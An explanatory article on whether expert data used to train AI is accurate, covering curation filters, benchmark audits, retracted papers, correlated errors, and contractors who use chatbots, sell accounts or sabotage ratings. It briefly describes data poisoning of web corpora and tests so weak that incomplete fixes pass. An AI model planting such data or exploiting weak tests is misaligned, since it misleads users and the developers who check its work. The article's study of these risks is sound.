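# Is the expert knowledge used to train AI systems accurate, and can it be manipulated or machine-written?

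## Where do AI systems get their expert knowledge?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people ask them medical, legal and scientific questions. Their answers rely on expert data, which is training material meant to convey specialist knowledge. Some of it is published in journal articles, textbooks, court opinions and the many web pages that retell them. AI developers pay doctors, lawyers and scientists to produce the rest by writing examples, grading answers and creating marking schemes.

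Developers train a model in two main stages. The first and by far the larger is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, mostly taken from the web. In post-training, developers continue training the model on smaller sets of examples and judgements, which shape how it answers. Many systems also look up documents when someone asks a question, which is called retrieval. Both expert knowledge and mistakes can enter by any of these routes.

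For example, doctors often start patients with rheumatoid arthritis on 7.5 mg of methotrexate once a week. The same dose taken every day can kill, so changing "week" to "day" would make an accurate sentence about the drug dangerous.

### From the journal to the corpus

Builders of open training corpora mostly start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages copied by automatic programs called crawlers. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus, and 100% of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents. Many sites shut crawlers out with technical blocks or legal terms. If the weekly dose appears in a journal article and on a clinic's page for patients, and only the journal's publisher shuts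 crawlers out, the corpus will contain only the clinic's retelling.

A series of steps called a curation pipeline then turns the saved pages into a corpus. Graf and colleagues rebuilt the pipeline for Dolma 3. Software first reduces each page to plain text and removes menus and boilerplate. Rule-based filters drop pages from blocklisted addresses and pages whose length, word length, share of symbols or amount of repetition falls outside set limits. A language filter keeps a page if a classifier puts the probability of English above 0.65 and the page contains at least two very common English words. A quality classifier scores the remaining pages, and the pipeline keeps those that clear the threshold for their topic. Another step removes duplicate documents.

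None of these steps checks whether a dose is correct. A page with "daily" in place of "weekly" has the same length, the same language and almost the same style as the correct page, so the filters would score the two alike. Some text that outsiders plant on purpose gets through for the same reason.

### How a model stores a claim

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in each document the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that make it up, so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, write out the quantity that training minimises. In slightly simplified form it is

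L(θ) = − Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens in the document; θ)

where θ stands for the parameters and the sum runs over every token of every document. If the model gives "weekly" a probability of 0.1 after the words "methotrexate 7.5 mg once", the penalty at that position is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. At a probability of 0.9 the penalty falls to about 0.1.

Now suppose that 90 pages have "weekly" at that point and ten have "daily". The sum is smallest when the model gives "weekly" a probability of 0.9 and "daily" 0.1, the same proportions as in the text. In practice, the probabilities will not match these proportions exactly, because the surrounding text differs from page to page and a model can draw on related material, such as warnings about overdoses. The model stores a claim about methotrexate as a tendency to continue certain sentences in a certain way, not as an entry that someone could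 open and correct.

The training objective has no term for the author either, so a journal article and a forum post are weighted equally unless the developer deliberately repeats the more trusted one. If a page names its source, the model is trained to predict that name like any other text. A model may well learn that a journal's name tends to appear near a claim, and print it when someone asks for a reference. It generates the reference the same way it generates the claim, and nothing in the objective ties either one to the document it was learned from. This is an inference from the form of the objective, not a measurement of how well models recall their sources, but it is enough to explain why a model's own account of where it learned something is poor evidence.

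Repetition helps models learn facts, up to a point. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) pretrained small models (360 million parameters) on data that repeated invented facts a varying number of times. The models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose steeply over roughly the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. According to the literature review in *FictionalQA* (2025), larger models memorise text after fewer repetitions, and too much repetition can make a model worse overall. Models can also lose facts during training. The one-billion-parameter model in *LMEnt* (2025) both gained and lost facts throughout pretraining.

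Varied wording matters at least as much. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and trained models from scratch on their biographies. They then trained each model further on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested it on the other half. With one biography per person, a model reproduced the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, it answered 96.6%. Varied texts seem to have taught the models to link facts directly to a person's name, which was enough to predict the person's employer in tests of the models' internal states. After a single fixed text, the employer became predictable only once the model had processed the sentences leading up to it.

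Lee and colleagues tested how the form of expert text affects what models learn from it, keeping the amount of text equal. They used twelve medical case reports, twelve US appeal court opinions and twelve computer science papers, all too recent to be in the models' original training data. In the experiment closest to ordinary pretraining, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 34.3% on multiple-choice questions about the documents before training on them. Training on repeated copies of the originals raised the score to 37.2%, and adding nine paraphrases of each barely helped (37.5%). Training only on versions rewritten as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a question-and-answer page gave 42.3%. The originals kept an advantage only when the model had to complete a sentence close to the source's wording.

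These gains are small and come from 36 documents, and the smallest model in the study benefited little. Still, they matter for accuracy, because what a model learns about methotrexate may depend less on the journal article than on how clinics, forums and textbooks interpreted it. Removing duplicate documents also does not remove a mistake that a hundred pages repeat in different words.

### What a paid physician adds

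After pretraining, the developer might hire a physician to work on questions about arthritis drugs. She may write an example answer, and the developer then fine-tunes the model on it. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples, usually with the same next-token objective as pretraining.

She may instead compare two of the AI model's answers and mark the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a common way to use such rankings, gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), which depends only on the difference between the scores. If both answers wrongly tell the patient to take methotrexate every day and she picks the more clearly written one, her ranking still pushes the AI model towards a wrong answer, unless the form lets her reject both.

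An expert may also write a rubric, a list of criteria worth points. For example, an answer might earn points for giving the dose as weekly, warning against daily use, and asking about kidney function. Software, often another language model, then scores many answers against the rubric, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. This makes wide use of a little expert time, but a mistake in the rubric affects every answer scored with it.

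It is uncertain how firmly later training of this sort can fix a fact in a model. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a four-billion-parameter model twenty invented facts in sequence, such as that a metal named Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The final model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts when it had trained on one repeated statement per fact, and 46% when it had trained on 24 varied examples per fact. Even when the model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, it typically kept about 69% of the extra probability that training had given to the statement itself. A wrong dose could presumably remain in a model in the same way without showing up in an ordinary test.

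In the same experiment, when the researchers put the relevant fact into the prompt, the original model answered 91% of the questions correctly without further training (on a more lenient marking scale than the one behind the 1% and the 46%). Retrieval systems work in a similar way. They search a collection of documents or the web and add what they find to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from that text. Correcting a document can change the answer the same day, and readers can open the page and check it. But the page may be wrong too, and the model may misread it.

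### The trade in expert data

A sizeable industry now supplies AI developers with physicians and other specialists. Its best-known company, Mercor, began as a hiring platform. In November 2026 it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, says it has gross revenue of $3 billion a year at its current rate and over 100 customers, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. The same article gives higher valuations for two rivals: about $29 billion for Scale AI when Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025, and about $24 billion for Surge AI, as estimated by Forbes. Snorkel AI is smaller, with a valuation of $3.5 billion and, by its own count, tens of thousands of specialists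 in fields such as coding, law and medicine. Its chief executive told Reuters that experts devise the tasks and rubrics while AI does much of the quality checking, in a report published by CNA as *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*.

Experts help train AI in several ways. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* describes lawyers, medical doctors and holders of doctorates who grade model answers. According to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, Mercor's experts write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make the model fail, then correct its answer. *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, lists astronomers, psychologists, investment bankers and comedians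 among the people Mercor looks for. In the same report, a Mercor spokeswoman admitted that some contractors have used AI to do their critiques of AI.

Nobody outside these companies can say how many experts take part. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, claims that Mercor's network has more than five million. According to Dagens PS, he had earlier told Fast Company that it had over 100,000, and Mint reports that the company hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. The pay figures are more consistent with the smaller counts. Mercor's website listed payments of over $4 million a day and average pay of $111 an hour. That is about 36,000 hours of work a day, or about 4,500 people working full days. Even allowing for growth since then, most of the five million are very unlikely to be doing regular paid work.

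Advertised rates are high for some professions, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

| Work | Advertised or reported pay per hour | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | up to $400 | Bloomberg, in PYMNTS |
| Dermatologist | up to $250 | Wall Street Journal, in Mint |
| Physician | $110–250 | Mercor, in Dagens PS |
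| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | Bloomberg, in PYMNTS |
| Lawyer | $60–150 | Mercor, in Dagens PS |
| Software engineer | up to $120 | Bloomberg, in PYMNTS |
| AI trainer, average for the industry | $31 | Mercor's compilation from job sites, in Dagens PS |

Most of these figures are offers, often upper limits, and not everyone gets them. Tangermann (2026) notes in *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI* that Mercor dismissed thousands of data labellers in 2025, then rehired them on a similar project for considerably less pay.

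### Three faults and four questions

Expert data can go wrong through honest error, as when someone types "daily" by mistake in the journal article, an editor misses it, and the clinic copies it. People can also plant falsehoods deliberately, perhaps by posting the daily dose under hundreds of web articles in the hope that a crawler will pick it up. Researchers call this data poisoning when the aim is to change a model's output or behavior. Another problem is undisclosed machine authorship, as when the physician pastes in a chatbot's answer and submits it as her own.

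Unlike the other faults, machine authorship can occur in text that is correct. But the developer has still paid for an independent human judgement and received a model's output, with any mistakes the model made. The faults can also combine, as when a chatbot's answer contains the mistaken daily dose and a tired contractor passes it on in good faith.

Someone who wants to check a text about methotrexate therefore has four separate questions to ask:

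- Who made it?
- Has anyone altered it since?
- Did a person write it?
- Is it true?

Answering one of these four questions settles little about the others. A publisher's digital signature can show that the article came from the journal and that nobody has changed it, but the article may still contain the misprint. Software that correctly identifies a page as human writing does not check whether the dose is right. A pharmacist who compares the page with the drug's official label can determine whether the dose is right without knowing who or what wrote the page. In the expert-data trade, a physician's licence can seem to answer all four questions, but it is direct evidence only of who submitted the work.

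## How accurate is expert material before anyone tampers with it?

AI developers don't publish most of the examples and rubrics they buy, so outsiders cannot count the mistakes in them. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions and answers that researchers use to score models, are easier to inspect. Specialists write or screen the harder ones. In 2025 and 2026, auditors rechecked four well-known benchmarks and objected to between about one in six and two in five of the questions, depending on the benchmark and how they counted.

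### Four audits

FrontierMath consists of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical one takes a specialist several hours. Since 11 May 2026, the page for its first version, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, has carried a notice that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed on 12 June and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and deleted 12, leaving 338. The review covered the whole set, so the 42% figure has no sampling error. The error rate was no higher among the hardest problems, where 19 of 50 needed correction or removal, compared with 128 of the other 300. Some of these errors may have been in the wording, such as a missing assumption, rather than in the answer.

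Programming benchmarks use tests in place of an answer key, small programs that run a model's code and check what it does. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from real bug reports in open-source software. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers screen 1,699 such problems, three to each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the 500, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every objection. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

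That percentage applies only to problems that a model kept failing, where you would expect to find bad tests. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, and the audit did not cover 362 of the problems. The most common flaw was tests that required details missing from the task description. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", so correct solutions that gave the function another name failed. Another task described one bug, but its tests checked fixes for three.

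OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken. These counts are 27% and 34% of the full set. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The estimate leaves out any faults among the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

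The engineers also found that 9.4% of all the tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. Such tests inflate a model's benchmark score, and in training they would reward bad work, as would a rubric that gave points for naming methotrexate without checking how often the patient takes it. However, both coding sets reuse tests that software maintainers wrote for their own purposes, so they are better evidence of how well experts screen material than of how well they write it.

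Humanity's Last Exam comes closer to the work of a paid physician or chemist. Nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, wrote its 2,500 public questions, and the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using one of its agents and independent specialists. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the verdict on the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question.

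Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), who made the exam, replied in a revised version of their paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*. They confirm that reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes, but they dispute the size of the problem. They ran two audits of 300 questions each, in which experts from US research universities checked the answers and the question writers could defend them. After the first audit, they removed or revised questions with similar weaknesses. In the second, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. With a sample of 300, chance could move that figure by about four percentage points either way.

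In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, Phan and colleagues put the rate at about 18%. It rises to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if a single dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. The choice of counting rule therefore explains more than half of the gap between the two estimates. They also point out that some answers rest on the contributors' own laboratory work. Such an answer can be correct even if the published literature contradicts it, but a reader then has only the contributor's word for it.

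### Why hard questions collect mistakes

Part of the error rate in Humanity's Last Exam comes from how the organisers chose questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper published in Nature, describes the process. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts to submit a question. Software tested each one on several leading models and kept the roughly 13,000 that the models failed. Experts and organisers narrowed these to 6,000 candidates and then to the final set.

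A filter that removes questions models can answer will keep almost every question with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers correctly does not match the key. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models can answer 90% of the sound ones. The filter removes 855 sound questions and keeps the other 95, along with practically all of the 50 bad ones. The filtering alone raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to 34%.

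The same calculation in reverse gives an estimate of how often the exam's contributors were wrong. About 19% of attempts passed the filter. If nearly every attempt with a wrong answer key passed, and later review removed good and bad questions at the same rate, wrong keys in only 3% of attempts would have been enough to produce 15.4% in the final set. The estimate is rough because it counts every disagreement as an error and ignores repeated attempts at the same question. Still, it suggests that the contributors could have been right most of the time.

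Expert data that developers buy has the same weakness. Mercor's experts write problems hard enough to make a model fail, according to Dagens PS. If a physician believes something false about methotrexate, she will mark the model wrong whenever it answers her question correctly. Unless someone else checks her answer, the developer will pay for it and train on it.

The audits do not give an error rate for that trade, however, because all four sets are tests, not training data. Most paid work is probably easier to get right than a research-level question about chemistry, which would make training data more accurate. On the other hand, outsiders never see a private rubric, so they can't challenge it as they can a public benchmark. Nobody has published a comparison showing which of these matters more. But the audits do show that difficult material can be wrong even when qualified people wrote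 it and other qualified people approved it. Three engineers had approved each of the SWE-bench Verified problems in which the later audit found serious flaws.

### Error and disagreement

Telling patients to take methotrexate every day for arthritis is an error any pharmacist would recognize, but rheumatologists can differ within normal practice over whether to start a patient on 7.5 mg or 15 mg a week. An audit that counts every objection combines errors with these differences in judgment. A developer who asks several physicians to grade the same answer and treats the one who disagrees as mistaken also confuses the two.

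Researchers often measure agreement between graders with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would arise by luck. Suppose that two physicians each grade the same 100 answers from a model, with this result:

| | Second physician accepts | Second physician rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First physician accepts | 72 | 8 |
| First physician rejects | 8 | 12 |

They agree on 84 answers, which sounds good. But each physician accepts 80 of the 100. If they had graded at random with those habits, both would have accepted 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the answers and both would have rejected 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would have agreed on 68% anyway. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they actually fill:

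κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

If each reviewer had accepted only half of the answers and they had still agreed on 84%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.68. A data seller who advertises "84% agreement" has therefore left out the rate of chance agreement, which the buyer needs to interpret that figure.

OpenAI reviewed the same 286 programming tasks twice. An agent-assisted review rejected 200 of them, and engineers rejected 249. The two reviews could have agreed on at most 237 tasks, or 83%, if the engineers rejected all 200 that the agent-assisted review rejected. Chance alone would produce 65% agreement at these rejection rates, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be no higher than 0.51. A filter had already flagged all of these tasks as suspicious, and the two reviews would probably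 have agreed more often on a set with plenty of obviously sound tasks.

Comparable figures for physicians who grade model answers are harder to find. Phan and colleagues cite HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that scores health answers against physicians' rubrics, for its finding that expert physicians often disagree on complex health topics. That finding is not enough to calculate a kappa, which also requires each physician's rate of acceptance.

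Even mathematicians have to make judgement calls when they grade proofs. At a meeting at Harvard, a group of them spent two days grading proofs by AI systems, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, but some proofs were borderline, so the final scores were slightly uncertain. This uncertainty is visible in a chart published by Harvard FAS, which gives each reviewer's grade for each problem. A developer who buys only one grade per answer cannot tell which grades were close calls.

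High agreement does not make a grade correct either. Two physicians who learned the same outdated advice could accept and reject the same answers, with a kappa of 1, and be wrong about all of them.

### Mistakes in the published record

Paid experts learned much of what they know from the published literature, and pretraining also draws on it directly. Some of that literature is false. Editors retract a paper when they no longer trust its findings, whether because of an honest mistake or misconduct. In 2023 they retracted more than 10,000 papers, according to a count in the journal Nature, most of them from journals published by one company, Hindawi. That was a record, but still well under 1% of the papers published in a year.

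Retractions can come late. The Lancet published Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism in 1998 and retracted it in 2010. The publisher can add a notice to its own page, but that doesn't change press reports, blog posts or saved copies of the paper. Curation filters don't check facts, so they let a retracted paper through as easily as a sound one.

In Wakefield's case this probably does little harm, because thousands of web pages explain what was wrong with his paper and a model learns from those too. But for an obscure study of a drug interaction, there may be no criticism online, only the paper and a few pages that cite it.

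In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to assess the quality of 217 widely discussed papers that had been retracted or had other serious problems, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and the model gave 190 of the papers fairly high scores. The researchers then asked the model repeatedly whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true, and about two-thirds of the replies were positive.

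GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, was answering from what it had learned in training. A current system that searches the web could find the retraction notice if it opens the publisher's page and not an old copy. The test is therefore better evidence about recall from training than about today's chatbots with search. It still shows that a model can learn a paper's claims without learning of the retraction, and give the user no sign that the retraction is missing.

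Retraction also reaches only the papers that someone has investigated. Paper mills are businesses that sell fabricated or worthless manuscripts to researchers who want to lengthen their CVs and are not trying to mislead AI systems. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly*, Reese Richardson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every 1.5 years and the number of retracted articles every 3.3 years. At those rates, suspected articles would quadruple in three years, while retractions would not quite double. Better detection may account for part of the growth in suspected articles. Machine-written papers add to the supply, but fabricated results are equally false whether a person or a machine wrote them.

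Much outdated expert text was written honestly and carefully. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of children at high risk of allergy not to give them peanuts until age three. A large trial published in 2015 found that feeding peanut to high-risk infants early greatly reduced peanut allergy, and in 2017 US guidelines recommended introducing it to the highest-risk infants at four to six months. The old leaflets and articles had reported the official advice correctly, so editors had no reason to retract them. A corpus can easily contain both the old and the new advice, and the training objective gives the new advice no extra weight for being newer.

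### A nonsense term that spread

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is meaningless, because "vegetative" describes a stage in the life of bacteria, not a type of microscopy. Aaron Snoswell, Kevin Witzenberger and Rayane El Masri traced its origin in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (2025). Software that digitised two papers from the 1950s seems to have read straight across two columns, joining "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other. Decades later the phrase appeared in papers by Iranian scientists, probably through a separate mistake in translating "scanning electron microscopy", which is a real technique. The Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. At the time of the investigation, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

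The three researchers then gave language models passages from the original papers and had the models continue the text. GPT-3 regularly produced the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also reproduced the error. The researchers thought Common Crawl was the most likely source of the phrase, but they could not inspect the companies' training data to confirm it.

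The case is harmless in itself, but useful because the phrase is so odd that nobody would invent it independently. Each appearance therefore comes from one of very few mistakes. But if a hundred pages gave the same wrong starting dose for a drug, a reader could not tell from the pages alone whether every author had checked it or ninety-nine had copied the first.

### Random and shared errors

Mistakes also do more harm in training when authors copy them from one another than when they make them independently. In the earlier example, ten of 100 pages about methotrexate had the same mistake, "daily". If those ten contain unrelated mistakes instead (one has "daily", one has "monthly", another has 75 mg, and so on), each wrong version gets a probability of only about 0.01, and the correct dose is the model's most probable answer by a wide margin. More pages make this result more reliable, because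 independent mistakes are spread across many wrong versions while the correct pages all give the same dose.

Now suppose that 60 of the 100 pages copied "daily" from one clinic's leaflet. The model will tend to give "daily" a probability of about 0.6, so its most probable answer will be the dangerous one. Collecting ten times as many pages does not help if the same proportion come from the leaflet.

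Statisticians have a formula for the simpler case of averaging numbers. If n sources each make errors with variance σ², and the correlation between any two sources' errors is ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Averaging 100 sources reduces the variance to a hundredth of the original if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), but only to about 0.21 if the correlation is 0.2, which is about what five independent sources would achieve. Adding more sources cannot bring it below 0.2. A language model faces a limit for the same reason, although it does not literally average its sources.

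Random errors still cancel only in part. A model that gives wrong doses a combined probability of 0.1 will sometimes print one, because chatbots often choose at random among likely words instead of always taking the most probable. When a fact appears on only three pages, as with a rare disease or a minor court ruling, there are also few correct pages to outweigh an error. The experiments with deliberately wrong training examples, described later, measure how much such errors matter in practice.

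Review by several experts also depends on their mistakes being independent. If three physicians each independently miss a given mistake 10% of the time, a majority of them will miss it only 2.8% of the time. If all three rely on the same outdated textbook, a majority will miss it as often as one physician would alone. Similarly, hiring more physicians to write more rubrics will dilute one physician's individual mistakes, but not a false belief they all learned from the same source.

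## How much supposedly human expert material is written by machines?

Physicians who ask the same chatbot the same question also share a source, even if they never meet. A developer might pay three physicians to judge an answer about methotrexate and receive three lightly reworded replies from one model.

### Contractors who use chatbots

Some contractors use AI to produce the expert material they are hired to write, although their contracts forbid it. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. According to one document, such projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three contractors said that people had been fired for using AI. One contractor admitted using it and shared an apparent termination letter,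 which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

Some contractors review the work of others and are instructed to look for AI use. Their instructions rule out AI-text detectors as unreliable, so they look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work. They must not tell suspected contractors which signs they noticed, because that would make future AI use easier to hide. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes any expert it confirms has used one.

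New Scientist interviewed other AI trainers in June 2026, and HuffPost Greece summarised what they said. "Alice" thought only the most careless get caught, since anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid its usual mannerisms. "Bob" had used AI against the rules before his employer promoted him to a job catching people who did the same. He checked screenshots that software took at random moments, and some showed a chatbot open in another tab. "Carol" at first used a model only to check her work against the guidelines, because she was afraid of losing her income. Now she uses one model to help write scenarios and another to help produce the files that go with them.

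Neither investigation gives a rate. One contractor quoted by Cox said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, which could mean 1% or 20%. People who agree to talk to a reporter about cheating are not a random sample. Dismissals reflect only the cases a company detects, so a company that dismisses more people may have more cheating or better reviewers.

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for several companies and sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately chose the worst. This sabotage doesn't involve machine authorship, but it weakens the same data. Suppose careful graders prefer the better of two answers 80% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If one grader in ten reverses every choice, the better answer wins only 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, and the difference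 shrinks to about 1.05. Training still pushes the model in the right direction, but less strongly. The contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference with hundreds of others rating, but said it felt like being paid to make AI worse, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. If a developer has only two specialists for a rare disease and one is a saboteur, only the other's ratings can offset the damage.

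### Accounts for sale

The person doing the work may not be the one the company hired. Two AlgorithmWatch reporters went undercover for *Scams and Shadow Workers* in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade accounts on AI-training platforms, mainly Scale AI's Outlier. Pay depends on the country where the account is registered, so a worker in Kenya can earn more by using a Canadian's account.

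The reporters posed as an account owner and advertised for someone to do the work for 40% of the earnings. They spoke to six people from Kenya. One said he handled tasks in maths, chemistry and biology and that the owner of a Canadian account already gave him half the earnings. Another complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier told the reporters that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it investigates suspicious accounts.

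It is hard to tell how large this market is. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* identified at least 100 Facebook groups offering real or fake accounts. About 40 of the groups have since been removed. Its reporters also saw internal records of Scale AI's efforts against such fraud, which included restrictions on users from some countries. Some of the sellers are evidently swindlers, so their claims about how many accounts they control are unreliable. When the reporters tried to buy an account, they paid $100 in two instalments and received only a demand for another $50.

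A Kenyan chemist using a Canadian's account may do excellent work without any machine-written text. But the qualifications on file are the Canadian's, so a physician's licence on file is no longer good evidence that a physician submitted a rubric about methotrexate.

Scale AI has had trouble with machine-written work too. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) summarises a 2025 Inc. magazine report on "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI programme meant to supply Google with specialists. Internal documents from March 2023 to April 2024 contain complaints about contributors who submitted gibberish, false information and GPT-generated reasoning. A former manager said that nobody verified the degrees that clients required. Supervisors were advised to check entries with the detector ZeroGPT, whereas the reviewers in Cox's documents may not use detectors.

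Scale AI disputed the story and said it removed spam before anything reached customers. If so, the documents show what contributors submitted, not what Google trained on. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider separately examined 85 Scale AI documents that anyone with the link could open. Some listed contractors suspected of cheating, but they don't give the rate of cheating either.

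### Measurements from online studies

Researchers have better figures for a related workforce, people paid to answer surveys and do small tasks online. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues asked 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They used keystroke records and a classifier to estimate that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. Journalists and researchers still quote this figure, although the sample was small and the task was unusually easy to hand to a chatbot.

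Later estimates depend heavily on the platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 participants about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They recorded keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs, and counted a participant as using a language model if at least one written answer seemed to involve one. The rate was below 10% on Prolific, a platform that many universities use, and above 80% on Mechanical Turk. They could not independently confirm any single case.

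Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, observed AI use more directly. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and matched the chats by time to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. A language model then judged whether the overlapping chats had supplied or materially shaped an answer. On 100 submissions that people also judged, the model agreed with them with a kappa of 0.76.

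ChatGPT had contributed to 1.0% of the submissions (between 0.7% and 1.3%, allowing for chance), and the researchers detected no rise over the three years. Although 68% of the workers had used it at least once, the 21 heaviest users, 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

Workers report much less AI use when asked directly. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, only 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI on a study. A method that hides individual answers put the figure at 14%, a difference that could be due to chance. But about 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those had used it on a study, like the workers whose chat histories the researchers read, the true share would be at least 43%. The volunteers who shared their chats may be unusual, and some people surely forget a single use years ago. Still, a data company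 that relies on its contractors' declarations would probably miss a lot of AI use.

The 1% figure also leaves out Claude, Gemini and every other chatbot, although three-quarters of the volunteers used another AI service more than once a month. But the sample did not include people who rarely use ChatGPT, who would presumably lower the rate.

The 1% figure can't be applied to the physicians and lawyers who train AI, because their work is too different from most Prolific studies, which are short and pay little. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI assistance was more common in longer and better-paid submissions, which suggests a higher rate for work such as writing a rubric at $150 an hour. But expert trainers have more to lose if they get caught, and some work under screenshot software, which suggests a lower one. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for them, so their rate could be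 well above 1% or below it.

One finding probably does carry over, because it concerns the buyers. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment and 99.7% of the rest. They decided on 60 assisted submissions to studies whose instructions explicitly banned AI, and paid for all of them. Apparently they either didn't notice the AI use or didn't act on it. Even researchers who do notice often rely on impressions. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from online workers reported seeing machine-written answers, and the sign they mentioned most often was a writing style that seemed like AI.

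### Approving a machine's suggestion

Many labelling systems show a person a model's suggested answer and ask them to correct it. A physician can review the suggestion, follow every rule, and still submit a label close to the model's answer under their own name.

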